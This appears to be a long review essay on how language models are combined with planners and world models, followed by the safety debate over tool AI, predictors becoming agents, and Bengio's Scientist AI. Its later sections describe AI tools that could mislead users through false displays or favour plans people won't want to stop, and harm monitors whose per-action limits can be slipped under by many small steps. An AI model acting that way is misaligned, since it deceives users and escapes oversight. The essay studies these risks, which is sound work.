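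In LLM+P, people wrote the rules for how actions work, so it tested only whether GPT-4 could describe a situation. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 write the rules too. GPT-4 received a short description of one action at a time, such as heating food in a microwave, and wrote the action's conditions and effects in PDDL. It also kept a growing list of the facts it had defined. The researchers ran the process twice because a fact introduced for one action often mattered for earlier ones. For example, GPT-4 might not define the fact that a cupboard is closed until it reached the action for opening one.

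GPT-4 wrote 41 actions this way, for two competition domains and a household robot. The validator VAL caught syntax errors, and people caught factual errors by reading the rules in plain English. GPT-4 then corrected the rules using this feedback. A person has to correct a rule only once for every later plan to benefit, which is an advantage over checking each plan. Guan and colleagues used the corrected rules to solve 48 planning tasks, and also to check plans that a language model had written. Checking made those plans much better on average, but the language model's own planning ability still limited the results.

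Kambhampati and colleagues generalized the idea of checking in a framework called LLM-Modulo. A language model proposes a complete plan, outside programs test it, and any problems they find are added to the next prompt. They argue that this avoids two limits of classical planners, which can represent only certain kinds of task and may search for a very long time. Any plan that passes is still correct if the checkers are correct.

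But in LLM-Modulo the language model still has to find the plan, which it does by guessing. If each proposal has an independent 34% chance of being valid, which was GPT-4's score on plain Blocksworld, 15 proposals will almost always include a valid one. If the chance is 1%, 15 proposals will include a valid one only 14% of the time, and it takes 69 proposals to reach a 50% chance. Useful feedback from the checker can improve these odds, but even a perfect checker can't compensate if the model's proposals are rarely close to a valid plan.

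### Game rules as Python

PDDL is awkward for games with opponents, dice or hidden cards. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the rules in Python instead, in *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025). The system first plays five games with random moves and records every step. Gemini receives these records and the rules in English, and writes functions that list the legal moves, compute the next state, return what each player sees, and give the score.

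Each recorded step becomes a test. If a player dropped a disc in column 3 and it landed in the bottom row in the real game, the program must give the same result. When a test fails, Gemini receives the error message and revises the code, for up to 500 calls. For five games without hidden information, the code passed all its tests after an average of 2 to 17 calls and was right on at least 99.9% of the steps in a separate test set.

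Monte Carlo tree search then plays the game, running 1,000 simulations through the code before each move. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same approach and points out that the search needs no further training if the code is correct, which is almost the strongest form of the original claim.

Lehrach and colleagues tested the system against Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves, and against a player that used the same kind of search with the true rules. In each game, the system played 200 matches against each opponent and moved first in half of them. A player that tried an illegal move forfeited the match.

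| Game | Wins–losses–draws against Gemini | Wins by forfeit | Wins–losses–draws against search with the true rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5–0–195 | 0 | 0–0–200 |
| Connect Four | 200–0–0 | 3 | 97–103–0 |
| Larger tic-tac-toe (new) | 182–17–1 | 0 | 125–75–0 |
| Small chess variant (new) | 200–0–0 | 189 | 67–60–73 |
| Backgammon | 200–0–0 | 200 | 15–185–0 |

The results in Connect Four and the larger tic-tac-toe are the clearest evidence that search helped. Gemini wrote correct code for the rules of both games and made almost no illegal moves, but it lost nearly every game. In backgammon and the chess variant, Gemini lost mostly by breaking the rules, so the planner's wins there are weak evidence about planning. The agents weren't told which moves were legal, which favored the player with a program to list them.

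The backgammon results in the last column are inconsistent. According to the written summary, neither program clearly won any of the five games, but in the detailed results the generated code lost at backgammon 185 times out of 200. Either the table contains a mistake or the generated code played very badly despite being right on 99.9% of test steps.

The system also did well in four of five games with hidden information, where Gemini wrote an additional function to guess the hidden cards. It lost to Gemini in Hand of War, a new card game. Its success at gin rummy is misleading because Gemini forfeited at least 99% of those games. The code for gin rummy still failed about a fifth of its tests after 500 calls, probably because the scoring has so many stages. The system itself forfeited 94% of its gin rummy games against search that used the true rules.

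The search needed little guidance in these games. To judge a new position, the program usually played ten random games from it. Gemini also wrote value functions, and the best was chosen by a tournament inside the generated game. These functions helped in only two of the ten games. One was the larger tic-tac-toe, where the program beat a search that had the true rules but no value function. Lehrach and colleagues also trained policy networks inside the generated games for 10 million steps each. In the games without hidden information, these networks nearly always did worse than the search, and in Connect Four they lost every game to it.

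In small games, an ordinary search using an exact world model was enough to beat the language model that had written the world model. The same search might not play Go well, since earlier Go programs also had exact rules and still played poorly.

### Passing every test and still losing

The recorded games used as tests come from random play, but a good player reaches different positions. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) measured how much this can matter by adding a rule to the small chess variant. If a game reaches 100 moves with both generals alive, the player with more pieces wins. The rule decided 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent programs.

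He then compared a search whose model included the rule with one whose model left it out. Each played 2,400 games against an opponent with the true rules. The search with the rule scored 49.5%, counting draws as half, and the search without it scored 40.4%. The incomplete model was right on at least 98% of the states its planner visited, but it was wrong about who had won.

If a rule appears in a fraction r of random games, a test of N games misses it with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. With r = 2.5%, that probability is about 36% for 40 games and less than 1% for 200. In Aguilar Martín's experiment, GPT-5.4-mini wrote the code 20 times from a description that left the rule out. In ten of those runs, the rule didn't come up in the 40-game sample, and nine of the ten programs passed the test but scored only 34.5% in play. In the other ten, the rule did come up, and no program passed because the model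 never inferred the missing rule from the examples. When the description included the rule, all 20 programs passed, and play was almost as good as with the true rules.

The failure therefore began with an incomplete description, which the test did not catch. This is easier to repair than an error in a neural network. In a second game, Beacon, Aguilar Martín planted an error in the function that infers hidden states. The program lost every real game, but testing on 2,000 random games revealed no mistakes. Replacing one of the random games with a game played by a trusted planner exposed the error. For tic-tac-toe, he checked all 5,478 reachable states and found no error that affected play. Most games are far too large for that, so the best practical test is to check the model in the states the planner reaches.

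### Searching through the language model's own predictions

A language model can also predict the result of each action during the search, which avoids the separate step of writing the rules as code. Hao and colleagues tried this with a system called RAP in *Reasoning with Language Model Is Planning with World Model* (2023). One language model proposes actions, predicts the resulting states and estimates how promising they are, while Monte Carlo tree search decides which to explore. On short Blocksworld tasks, RAP with a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model did a third better than GPT-4 with step-by-step prompting. Search can therefore help even when the language model's predictions are imperfect, at least when plans are short. Guan and colleagues object that using a language model this way adds another layer of errors, whereas a program computes the result of an action exactly.

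*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of model directly. The task simulates a software team that can ship features, fix bugs or clean up its code. Messy code builds up as "debt", and every four units of debt add a bug at each step. The score after 12 steps is features shipped minus bugs minus half the debt. A small language model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, read these rules. In one version it turned them into code once, and in the other it predicted every next state itself.

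The planner tried every sequence of actions up to a fixed horizon and carried out the best one in the real simulation.

| Method | Steps ahead | Score | Planning time for the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search through the generated code | 3 | 7.5 | 0.03 s |
| Search through the true rules | 3 | 7.5 | under 0.01 s |
| Simple rule with no model | – | 5.0 | under 0.01 s |
| Random actions | – | 3.8 | – |
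| Search through the language model's predictions | 2 | 0.0 | 86 s |

The same kind of search scored best with one model and worst with the other. In a separate test with unusually large numbers, the language model predicted only 40% of single steps correctly. At that rate, it would get both steps of a two-step prediction right only 16% of the time.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The search through the language model looked only two steps ahead because a third would have taken too long, and there was no two-step search through the code to compare it with. When the language model's reply was unreadable, the program assumed that the action changed nothing, so the score of 0.0 mixes wrong predictions with badly formatted ones. Schwoebel and colleagues don't know how many there were of each. They were also testing their own framework, on one small task and with a weak model by 2026 standards.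 The difference in speed should apply more widely. The code ran about 15,000 steps per second, and the language model ran one step every three seconds. A stronger language model would predict better but would probably still be thousands of times slower than a few lines of Python.

In a related test of several kinds of model fitted to 10,000 recorded steps, a model's average accuracy was a poor predictor of how well the planner performed with it. Two models were right on 70% and 75% of test steps, but the planner scored −2.6 with the first and 5.6 with the second.

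Language models that judge their own partial plans can also approve more bad steps than good ones, even when most of their judgments are right. Suppose one in 20 candidate steps is good and the judge is right 90% of the time. For every 20 candidates, it will approve on average 0.9 good steps and 1.9 bad ones, so two thirds of the approved steps are bad. If the judge is right 99% of the time, about five in six approved steps are good. *When Is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen et al., 2024) reports experiments on database queries and math problems in which tree search was clearly better than ranking a set of complete answers only if the judge was at least 90% accurate. The language models tested as judges were less accurate than that, and tree search took at least 10 to 20 times as long for almost no gain.

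This may explain part of Tree of Thoughts' poor result in LLM+P's tests, although the 200-second limit must also have hurt a method that calls GPT-4 at every step. Today's reasoning models try out and reject steps in their own text, and their results show that a language model can learn to do this well. The older results apply to models that weren't trained to do so.

A language model can also use an exact world model as a tool. Schwoebel and colleagues tested this on 40 programming problems, where the tool runs a proposed program and reports whether it passes its tests. They first trained two models on their own correct solutions, which raised one model's score from 80% to 85% and lowered the other's from 57% to 50%. When the models could then check each answer and try again up to five times, they reached 90% and 65%. Extra attempts alone would account for some of this gain, but without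 the tool nobody would know which attempt to keep. The stronger model called the tool less often, averaging 1.45 calls per problem against 2.65. GPT-6 Astra went further in the ARC-AGI-3 games, where it wrote both the model of a game and the search program.

### Letting the language model write the guidance

A search with an exact model still needs guidance on harder tasks, and a language model can write the guidance too. *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025), by Corrêa and colleagues, tested this on domains from the 2023 planning competition. For each domain, a language model wrote several Python functions that estimate how far a state is from the goal. The researchers tried each function on practice tasks and kept the best. The planner then used that function in greedy best-first search, which always continues from the state with the lowest estimate.

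The generated functions solved 373 of 720 tasks, compared with about 240 for a standard relaxation heuristic in the same planner. They also beat that heuristic in Fast Downward, although their own planner was written in Python and was much slower. According to the NeurIPS version, they were competitive with the strongest method that learns heuristics from training tasks, and the search examined fewer states in some domains.

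The relaxation heuristic is the kind of general guidance that Wentworth hoped would be enough for most problems. It solved a third of these tasks with no knowledge of the domain. Adding domain knowledge, which a language model supplied in a few lines of code, raised the number solved by more than half. Letting a language model write the heuristic is much safer than letting it write the plan. A bad heuristic can slow the search, but it can't produce an invalid plan, because the planner still takes every action from the exact rules.

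Each heuristic can also be reused for every task in its domain. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) notes that earlier methods wasted a lot of time calling the language model repeatedly during the search. It applies the same approach to tasks written in Rust, including some that are hard to express in PDDL, and often matches the best planners for tasks with numbers. A new domain still needs a new heuristic, so this takes more work than the claim's "short, general search program" would, but far less than playing the millions of practice games behind AlphaGo Zero's guidance.

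### Extracting a world model from a trained predictor

In all these systems, a language model writes the world model as text. *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner, 2025) instead extracts one from inside a trained network. Ruthenis imagined something close to this, where researchers read the world model out of a predictor and run an ordinary search over it.

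They trained small transformers on 100,000 random action sequences in each of five planning domains, including Blocksworld and Logistics. At every point, the network had to predict whether the next action was legal, without ever seeing the states in between. To connect its predictions to facts about the state, they added artificial actions that set up the starting state, and test actions that are legal only if a particular fact is true. For example, "test whether b is clear" is legal only when nothing is on b.

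Querying the trained network about every fact at every point in a sequence reconstructed the states, and counting over those states gave the rules. A fact that was true before an action in at least 95% of cases became a condition of that action, and the most common change afterwards became an effect. This produced the correct rule for stacking block A on block B. The hand must hold A and B must be clear, and afterwards A is on B, A is clear, the hand is empty and B is no longer clear.

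The researchers gave these rules to a standard planner. The table shows results for the larger tasks in three domains, with two kinds of network. The usual kind tracks each action's position in the sequence, while the other, called stick-breaking, favors the most recent relevant action. The first column in each pair gives the share of long sequences in which the network judged every action correctly.

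| Domain | Usual network: long sequences | Usual network: planning | Stick-breaking: long sequences | Stick-breaking: planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 24% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Logistics | 28% | 100% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Maze | 51% | 98% | 96% | 98% |

The usual network made mistakes on most sequences longer than those it had trained on, but the rules extracted from its short-sequence predictions worked almost perfectly for planning. Counting over many examples removed the occasional errors, and the planner could then apply the rules for as many steps as it needed. Rules extracted from the usual network on long sequences were useless in all three domains. A predictor that makes mistakes over a long horizon may therefore still contain a good world model, if it can be extracted in a form a planner can use.

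This result supports the original claim better than most of the language-model results, because the network learned only to predict, and an off-the-shelf planner used it to find plans for goals and starting states not seen in training. But the worlds were tiny, with fewer than 100 facts, and the test actions supplied the list of those facts. Nobody has a comparable list for the knowledge inside a large language model. Querying the network about every fact at every step already took a lot of computation, and the number of queries grows with the number of facts. The planner also used a relaxation heuristic rather than searching blindly.

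### Tasks that can't be written as exact code

Exact code requires a state that a program can list and rules that someone can specify completely. Board games, timetables, stock levels and many office procedures meet these conditions. The rules can also include chance if the odds are known. Schwoebel and colleagues had a language model write code for a queue in which a customer arrives with probability 0.3, and the arrival rates in the accepted programs were within 1.2 percentage points of that figure.

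Some tasks have exact rules that are hard to write as code. The small Qwen model's programs were right on every test of a world with four interacting rules, but on only 53% of tests with eight rules and 15% with sixteen. Gemini 2.5 Pro similarly failed to write correct rules for gin rummy. Using stronger models and writing the code in smaller pieces should make it possible to handle more complex rules.

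Writing a world model is harder when nobody can state the rules and the language model has to infer them. When Schwoebel and colleagues showed Qwen 1,000 recorded steps of the software-team task without the rules, its code was right on 43% of tests. Larger models did no better, because the random actions in the recording rarely built up enough debt to show its effect. A program that chose its own experiments identified the rule in all five versions tested, while passive observation failed in two. But the program chose among 108 candidate rules that the researchers had listed in advance.

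Many everyday tasks may have no exact program that describes them. A program can represent "the cup is on the table", but whether a wet cup slips from a robot's grip depends on friction, water and the exact position of the robot's fingers. Physics simulators are programs, but they only approximate such contacts. A system that works from camera images also has to decide which facts are true before it can apply any rule, and if it gets them wrong, its plan can fail even when the planning itself is perfect. No one can write exact rules for how a customer will react to an apology or whether a negotiation will fail. For these tasks, the planner has to use a learned or approximate model and handle its errors.

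## Does withholding the planner keep a predictor from becoming an agent?

Some researchers hope to make advanced AI safer by building systems that only predict. Such a system would answer questions about the world, and people would decide what to do with the answers. An agent, in contrast, chooses actions that serve an objective and has some way of carrying them out. If planning costs little once a good world model exists, this approach to safety has a weakness:

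1. Developers can build a strong predictor without building a planner.
2. Adding a planner costs little compared with building the predictor.
3. A strong predictor is therefore one short step from being an agent, and leaving the planner out gives little protection.

Narrow systems already satisfy the first premise. V-JEPA 2-AC learned to predict a robot arm's movements from recordings, without rewards, and its developers added a planner afterwards. It is less clear whether the premise holds for a predictor of people, markets and scientific experiments. Ruthenis, who expects the planner to be simple, concedes that advanced world-modeling might need general-purpose search.

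Of the four kinds of effort that planning requires, writing the program is nearly always small, so it hardly tests the second premise. The computation at each decision can be enormous, but good search guidance reduces it. The premise therefore depends mainly on how much training it takes to learn that guidance. It is false for Go, where the exact rules take almost no work to write down but the guidance took millions of practice games to learn. It looks better for DeepSeek R1, whose reasoning training took about 5–6% as much computation as its pretraining. The premise compares the effort of planning with the effort of building the predictor, so it is also easier to satisfy when the predictor is harder to build. A predictor of the whole world would take vastly more work than the rules of Go, so even guidance that needs a lot of training might be a small addition.

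The fourth difficulty, reliability, matters for any learned predictor. Adding a planner can expose the predictor's errors, and developers may then have to improve the predictor.

### Tool AI

The dispute goes back at least to 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He said the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps, for example, is a tool. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. Karnofsky expected much more advanced AI to work the same way. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the relevant part of his critique.

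Karnofsky had discussed the idea with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The program sketched in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) comes to this:

```
for each possible action:
    predict its outcome
    score the outcome
report the action with the best score
```

Replacing "report" with "carry out" in the last line turns Karnofsky's tool into an agent, so the tool already contains a planner and lacks only execution. Withholding the planner is stricter, because a pure predictor could estimate how long a given route will take but wouldn't compare routes. However, a user could take a few minutes to write a loop that calls the predictor on each route and compares the results.

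Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied that this loop hides most of the difficulty. No program can check every possible action, so a real tool needs a cleverer way to find good ones. His example was Rubik's Cube, where anyone can work out exactly what a sequence of turns will do. Mathematicians still needed 15 years to prove that some positions take at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. He meant this as a warning that a powerful tool would be complicated and hard to make safe. But the example is also evidence against the second premise, because it shows how much work can remain even when the predictions are perfect.

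Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check the plans. A chess program can justify a move only by showing billions of possible continuations, so the user has to trust a summary. Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools versus agents* that writing the summary is nearly the whole problem. A plan for a large project might consist of thousands of emails, payments and computer commands, and the user's judgment would depend on how the tool described them.

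The danger depends on what the tool's score measures. A navigation tool can score each route by how long the trip would take if the driver followed it, or score each possible display by when the driver will actually arrive after seeing it. Under the second rule, a false accident warning might score highest because it reliably keeps drivers off a slow scenic road. Displaying something is then an action, and the search includes ways to influence people. Armstrong's worst cases, in which the tool favors plans that people won't want to stop, mostly assume a score of this second kind. The first rule doesn't reward misleading anyone, though the tool's plan may still be harmful if the score leaves out something important.

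In the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that tools will lose to agents, partly because tools are slower. If a person's approval takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the pace. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) grants that superhuman performance may not require an agent, but it also expects practical pressure to turn non-agent systems into agents.

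Gwern's other reason challenges the first premise. A system that can choose its actions can also choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to work on a question, so it should become a better predictor than a system that can't. Gwern adds that the best agent must at least match the best tool, because an agent can always limit itself to answering questions. This is true of the best possible systems, given enough data, but it doesn't show how large the difference would be. Gwern also uses "action" broadly, to include choosing which part of an image to examine. A system that makes such choices plans in a sense, but its objective is a more accurate answer, which is very different from an objective about the state of the world.

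### Plans from predicting a skilled agent

A predictor can also produce plans without a search program. If it has learned how people behave, a user can describe a situation and have it predict what a skilled person would do next. The user carries out that action, adds the result to the description and requests another prediction. A program can run this loop too, which makes the system an agent even though nobody gave it a planner. Gwern considered the danger of agents inside tools mostly theoretical until GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text, turned out to be good at imitating agents.

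The probability rule behind this approach shows what the predictor must already have learned. In a situation s, the probability of an action a, given that the agent later reaches its goal, is

P(a | s, goal) = P(a | s) · P(goal | s, a) / P(goal | s).

Suppose a predictor has learned from recordings of random two-move play with the three blocks on the table. A random player chooses "b onto c" first with probability 1/6, and then finishes the tower with probability 1/3. No other first move can lead to the tower in two moves, so the chance of success from the start is 1/18. The rule gives

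(1/6 × 1/3) / (1/18) = 1.

Asked how successful games begin, the predictor outputs "b onto c" with certainty, although no player in the recordings was planning anything.

This works because one random recording in 18 succeeds. If a task had twenty steps, ten options at each step and only one working sequence, one random recording in 10²⁰ would succeed, and the predictor would have no successes to learn from. The factor P(goal | s, a) is a value function for the goal, and learning it is often the part of planning that takes the most computation. For longer tasks, the recordings have to come from people or programs that already plan well, or the network has to learn without such examples which actions lead to the goal. The searchless chess network, for example, learned from evaluations that a chess engine had made by searching.

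The predictor must also distinguish skilled behavior from ordinary behavior, since most recorded text and chess games come from non-experts. Asking it for a successful outcome does not reliably produce skilled choices. Suppose one option always pays $50, and a gamble pays $100 one time in a hundred and otherwise nothing. Everyone in the recordings who ended up with $100 took the gamble, so a perfectly accurate predictor, asked what such people did, will answer with the gamble, which is worth $1 on average. Asking what a careful expert would choose avoids this problem, but only if the predictor has learned how careful experts choose.

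GPT-4's low scores on PlanBench suggest that this approach had limited success in 2023. Later models scored far better, but their developers had trained them to solve problems, so their scores don't show what prediction alone can do.

If a predictor has learned to match skilled agents, withholding the planner gives almost no protection. The people who produced the training data did the planning, and the network learned the results. The first premise is also doubtful for a strong predictor of human affairs, because to predict an engineer's next design or a general's next move accurately, a system needs some way to arrive at the same plan, even if it doesn't use the plan.

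### Agents need world models, but do world models make agents?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), which sometimes comes up in this debate, addresses the opposite direction. It proves that any agent that can reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model.

Their theorem covers environments with a finite number of states, fixed probabilities and no dead ends, in which the agent can see the whole state. Each goal is a list of up to n sub-goals that the agent must reach in order, or a choice between several such lists. The agent counts as general if, for every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Someone who sees only its choices can then estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

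√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method asks the agent to choose between goals. For example, a researcher may want to know how often a robot succeeds when it tries to roll forward on a wet floor. The robot can either turn left first and then succeed at most k times in 100 attempts, or turn right first and then succeed more than k times in 100. A capable robot picks the option that is more likely to work. If the true chance of success is 70%, it will turn right when k is well below 70 and left when k is well above. By varying k, the researcher finds the point where the choice changes and so learns the probability.

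For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives a maximum error of about 0.07 with 101 sub-goals and 0.02 with 1,001. An agent needs no accurate model if it pursues only goals it can reach with its first action. Richens and colleagues proved that no useful limit on the probabilities can be derived from the choices of such an agent, even an optimal one. They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered a fairly accurate world model.

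*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to environments they see only in part. The new proof also requires the agent to succeed at far fewer goals.

The theorem supports part of the case against withholding. A general agent must learn a world model in some form, so a developer who has a strong predictor has already done work that every general agent requires. But the second premise is true only if the remaining work is small, and the theorem doesn't show how much remains. Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate world model, and may be far harder.

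The theorem also doesn't imply that anything with a world model is an agent. The rules of Go are a perfect world model, but they don't produce any moves until someone adds an objective and a way to choose moves. The theorem concerns what information an agent's choices contain. In principle, an accurate model contains enough information to work out a good policy for any goal, but the calculation can take impractically long. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that a system could have learned a world model and still fail at its goals because it plans badly, and that their proof doesn't show that an agent uses its world model for planning. A poster for the same work, *General agents need world models*, summarizes the result as "Agents = World models", which is a stronger claim than the proof supports.

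### Scientist AI

The most developed proposal for a predictor that is not an agent is Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues introduced in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Bengio, Richardson and colleagues give a mathematical argument for its safety in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). LawZero, a nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, announced this second paper in July in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

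Bengio and colleagues' training method changes the two parts of current training that they blame for unwanted goals. They say that learning to continue human text teaches a model to imitate human drives, and that rewarding it for answers people like teaches it to influence people.

First, a program converts the training text into statements that are true or false. It keeps direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations as facts, and records almost everything else as a claim that somebody made. If a company's website states that a drug cures migraine, the training data contains the statement "the company wrote in March that the drug cures migraine". The system treats "the drug cures migraine" as a separate, unobserved statement whose truth it has to estimate.

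The predictor then learns to output the probability of one statement given others. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a broad set of starting assumptions and all the training data. A second network, the Explainer, generates unobserved facts that could account for an observation. When the observation is a claim, these must include the claim being true. The drug's effectiveness might help explain the company's announcement, a doctor's letter and a patient's blog post, while the company's wish to sell the drug might explain only the announcement. Such comparisons are meant to teach the predictor what is true rather than what people tend to write.

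Finally, no part of training can depend on what happens when people use the predictions. The developers can't reward answers for their effects, or even choose between two versions of the predictor by how accurate they were in use. They can add new observations to the data, but only for a later training run.

Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor trained this way can forecast an agent's lies and schemes without lying or scheming itself. Descriptions of goals in the data are facts to explain, and training never favors an answer for its consequences. In planning terms, the design withholds an objective about the world. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues similarly divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and the means to act, and propose limiting only the last two.

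This partly answers the doubt about the first premise. The Explainer guides a kind of search by suggesting which hypotheses to consider, much as a policy suggests moves. A strong predictor may well need such a search, but the search can be purely to improve accuracy.

Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues consider harms that would require many coordinated wrong answers, and prove that

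probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C · R.

Possible predictors are grouped by how far they are from the training target. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were 10⁻¹² and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most their product, one in a billion.

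They expect R to be extremely small. In one example, a predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. Seriously harming 100 users would require it to wrongly approve 100 dangerous replies to each, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of predictors would make any given error and the errors were independent, a fraction 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ of predictors would make all 10,000. Bengio likewise argues in the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that agentic predictors take up an exponentially small part of the space of predictors.

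But the errors might have a common cause. If one predictor in a million contained a hidden process that approved every dangerous reply, R would be at least about one in a million, however many replies the harm required. Bengio and colleagues don't assume that the errors are independent. They argue that such a process would either show up in the system's explanations or make the system's predictions measurably worse, but they admit that this is not settled. Nobody can calculate C or R in practice. Tests could show that R is too large, but not prove that it is small. The inequality follows in a few lines if C is assumed to be limited, so the case for safety depends on that assumption and on R being small.

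Most of the design also hasn't been built yet. The paper lists requirements for the program that converts the text but doesn't provide one. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the design only requires changing the training objective and the way the data is processed, but developers would not start from an existing language model, so they would have to repeat much of the most expensive training to build a strong predictor of this kind.

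### Agents built around a predictor

Bengio and colleagues state that a system containing their predictor may be an agent even if the predictor is not. They expect ordinary code, which they call a scaffold, to query the predictor, use tools and decide what to release. Their guarantees cover goals that arise inside the predictor, but not deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built on top of it.

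Such an agent might not even need a search program. Bengio and colleagues argue that a user could in principle recover an ordinary language model's next-word predictions from their predictor by asking how likely each possible next word is. They make this point to show that converting the training text loses no information. It also means a scaffold could query the predictor for the next command an expert programmer would type, run that command, and repeat the process.

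Critics of Scientist AI object that people could unintentionally build agents around an oracle, a system that only answers questions. A network that rates chess moves is only a classifier, but it becomes a chess player if someone always plays the move with the highest rating. The searchless chess network works this way. If people routinely follow an oracle's advice, or a company feeds its answers into other software, the combination may pursue goals even though no single part was meant to.

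Defenders reply that it still matters how a system selects its answers. An agent changes its output to get the result it wants. If it wants a guard to open a door and learns that the guard always does the opposite of what it recommends, it will recommend keeping the door shut. An honest oracle, asked what is behind the door, gives the same answer whatever the guard will do with it, so the result depends on how the guard responds. The defenders concede that a scaffold with repeated feedback from the world could still produce a dangerous agent.

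This reply seems right about the predictor, and it is compatible with the argument against withholding. A Scientist AI might have no goals of its own and still be easy to turn into an agent that serves someone else's. That change would be easier to detect than in a system trained by reinforcement, because the goal would be written in the scaffold's code or in the questions it sends to the predictor, where others could inspect it.

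Predictions that affect their own accuracy are a harder case. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing if the published forecast is below 50%, and a 95% chance if the forecast is higher, because customers then withdraw their money. Forecasts of 2% and 95% would both be accurate, so accuracy can't be the basis for choosing between them, and the choice largely determines whether the bank survives. Bengio and colleagues have the scaffold select a forecast by a written rule, such as preferring the one with less predicted harm. Selecting a forecast this way is a small act of planning, and any system that publishes influential forecasts has to make such choices somehow.

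Bengio and colleagues also propose using the predictor as a check on agents. It estimates how much an action would raise the log-odds of a specified harm compared with doing nothing, and the scaffold blocks the action if the increase reaches a set limit. But small increases can add up over a long plan. If each of 100 actions raised the log-odds by 0.05 and the effects simply added, the total would be 5, enough to turn a 0.1% risk into about 13%. A check with a limit of 0.1 would approve every step. They therefore require separate evidence that the risk of the whole sequence stays acceptable, and leave how to provide it to future work.
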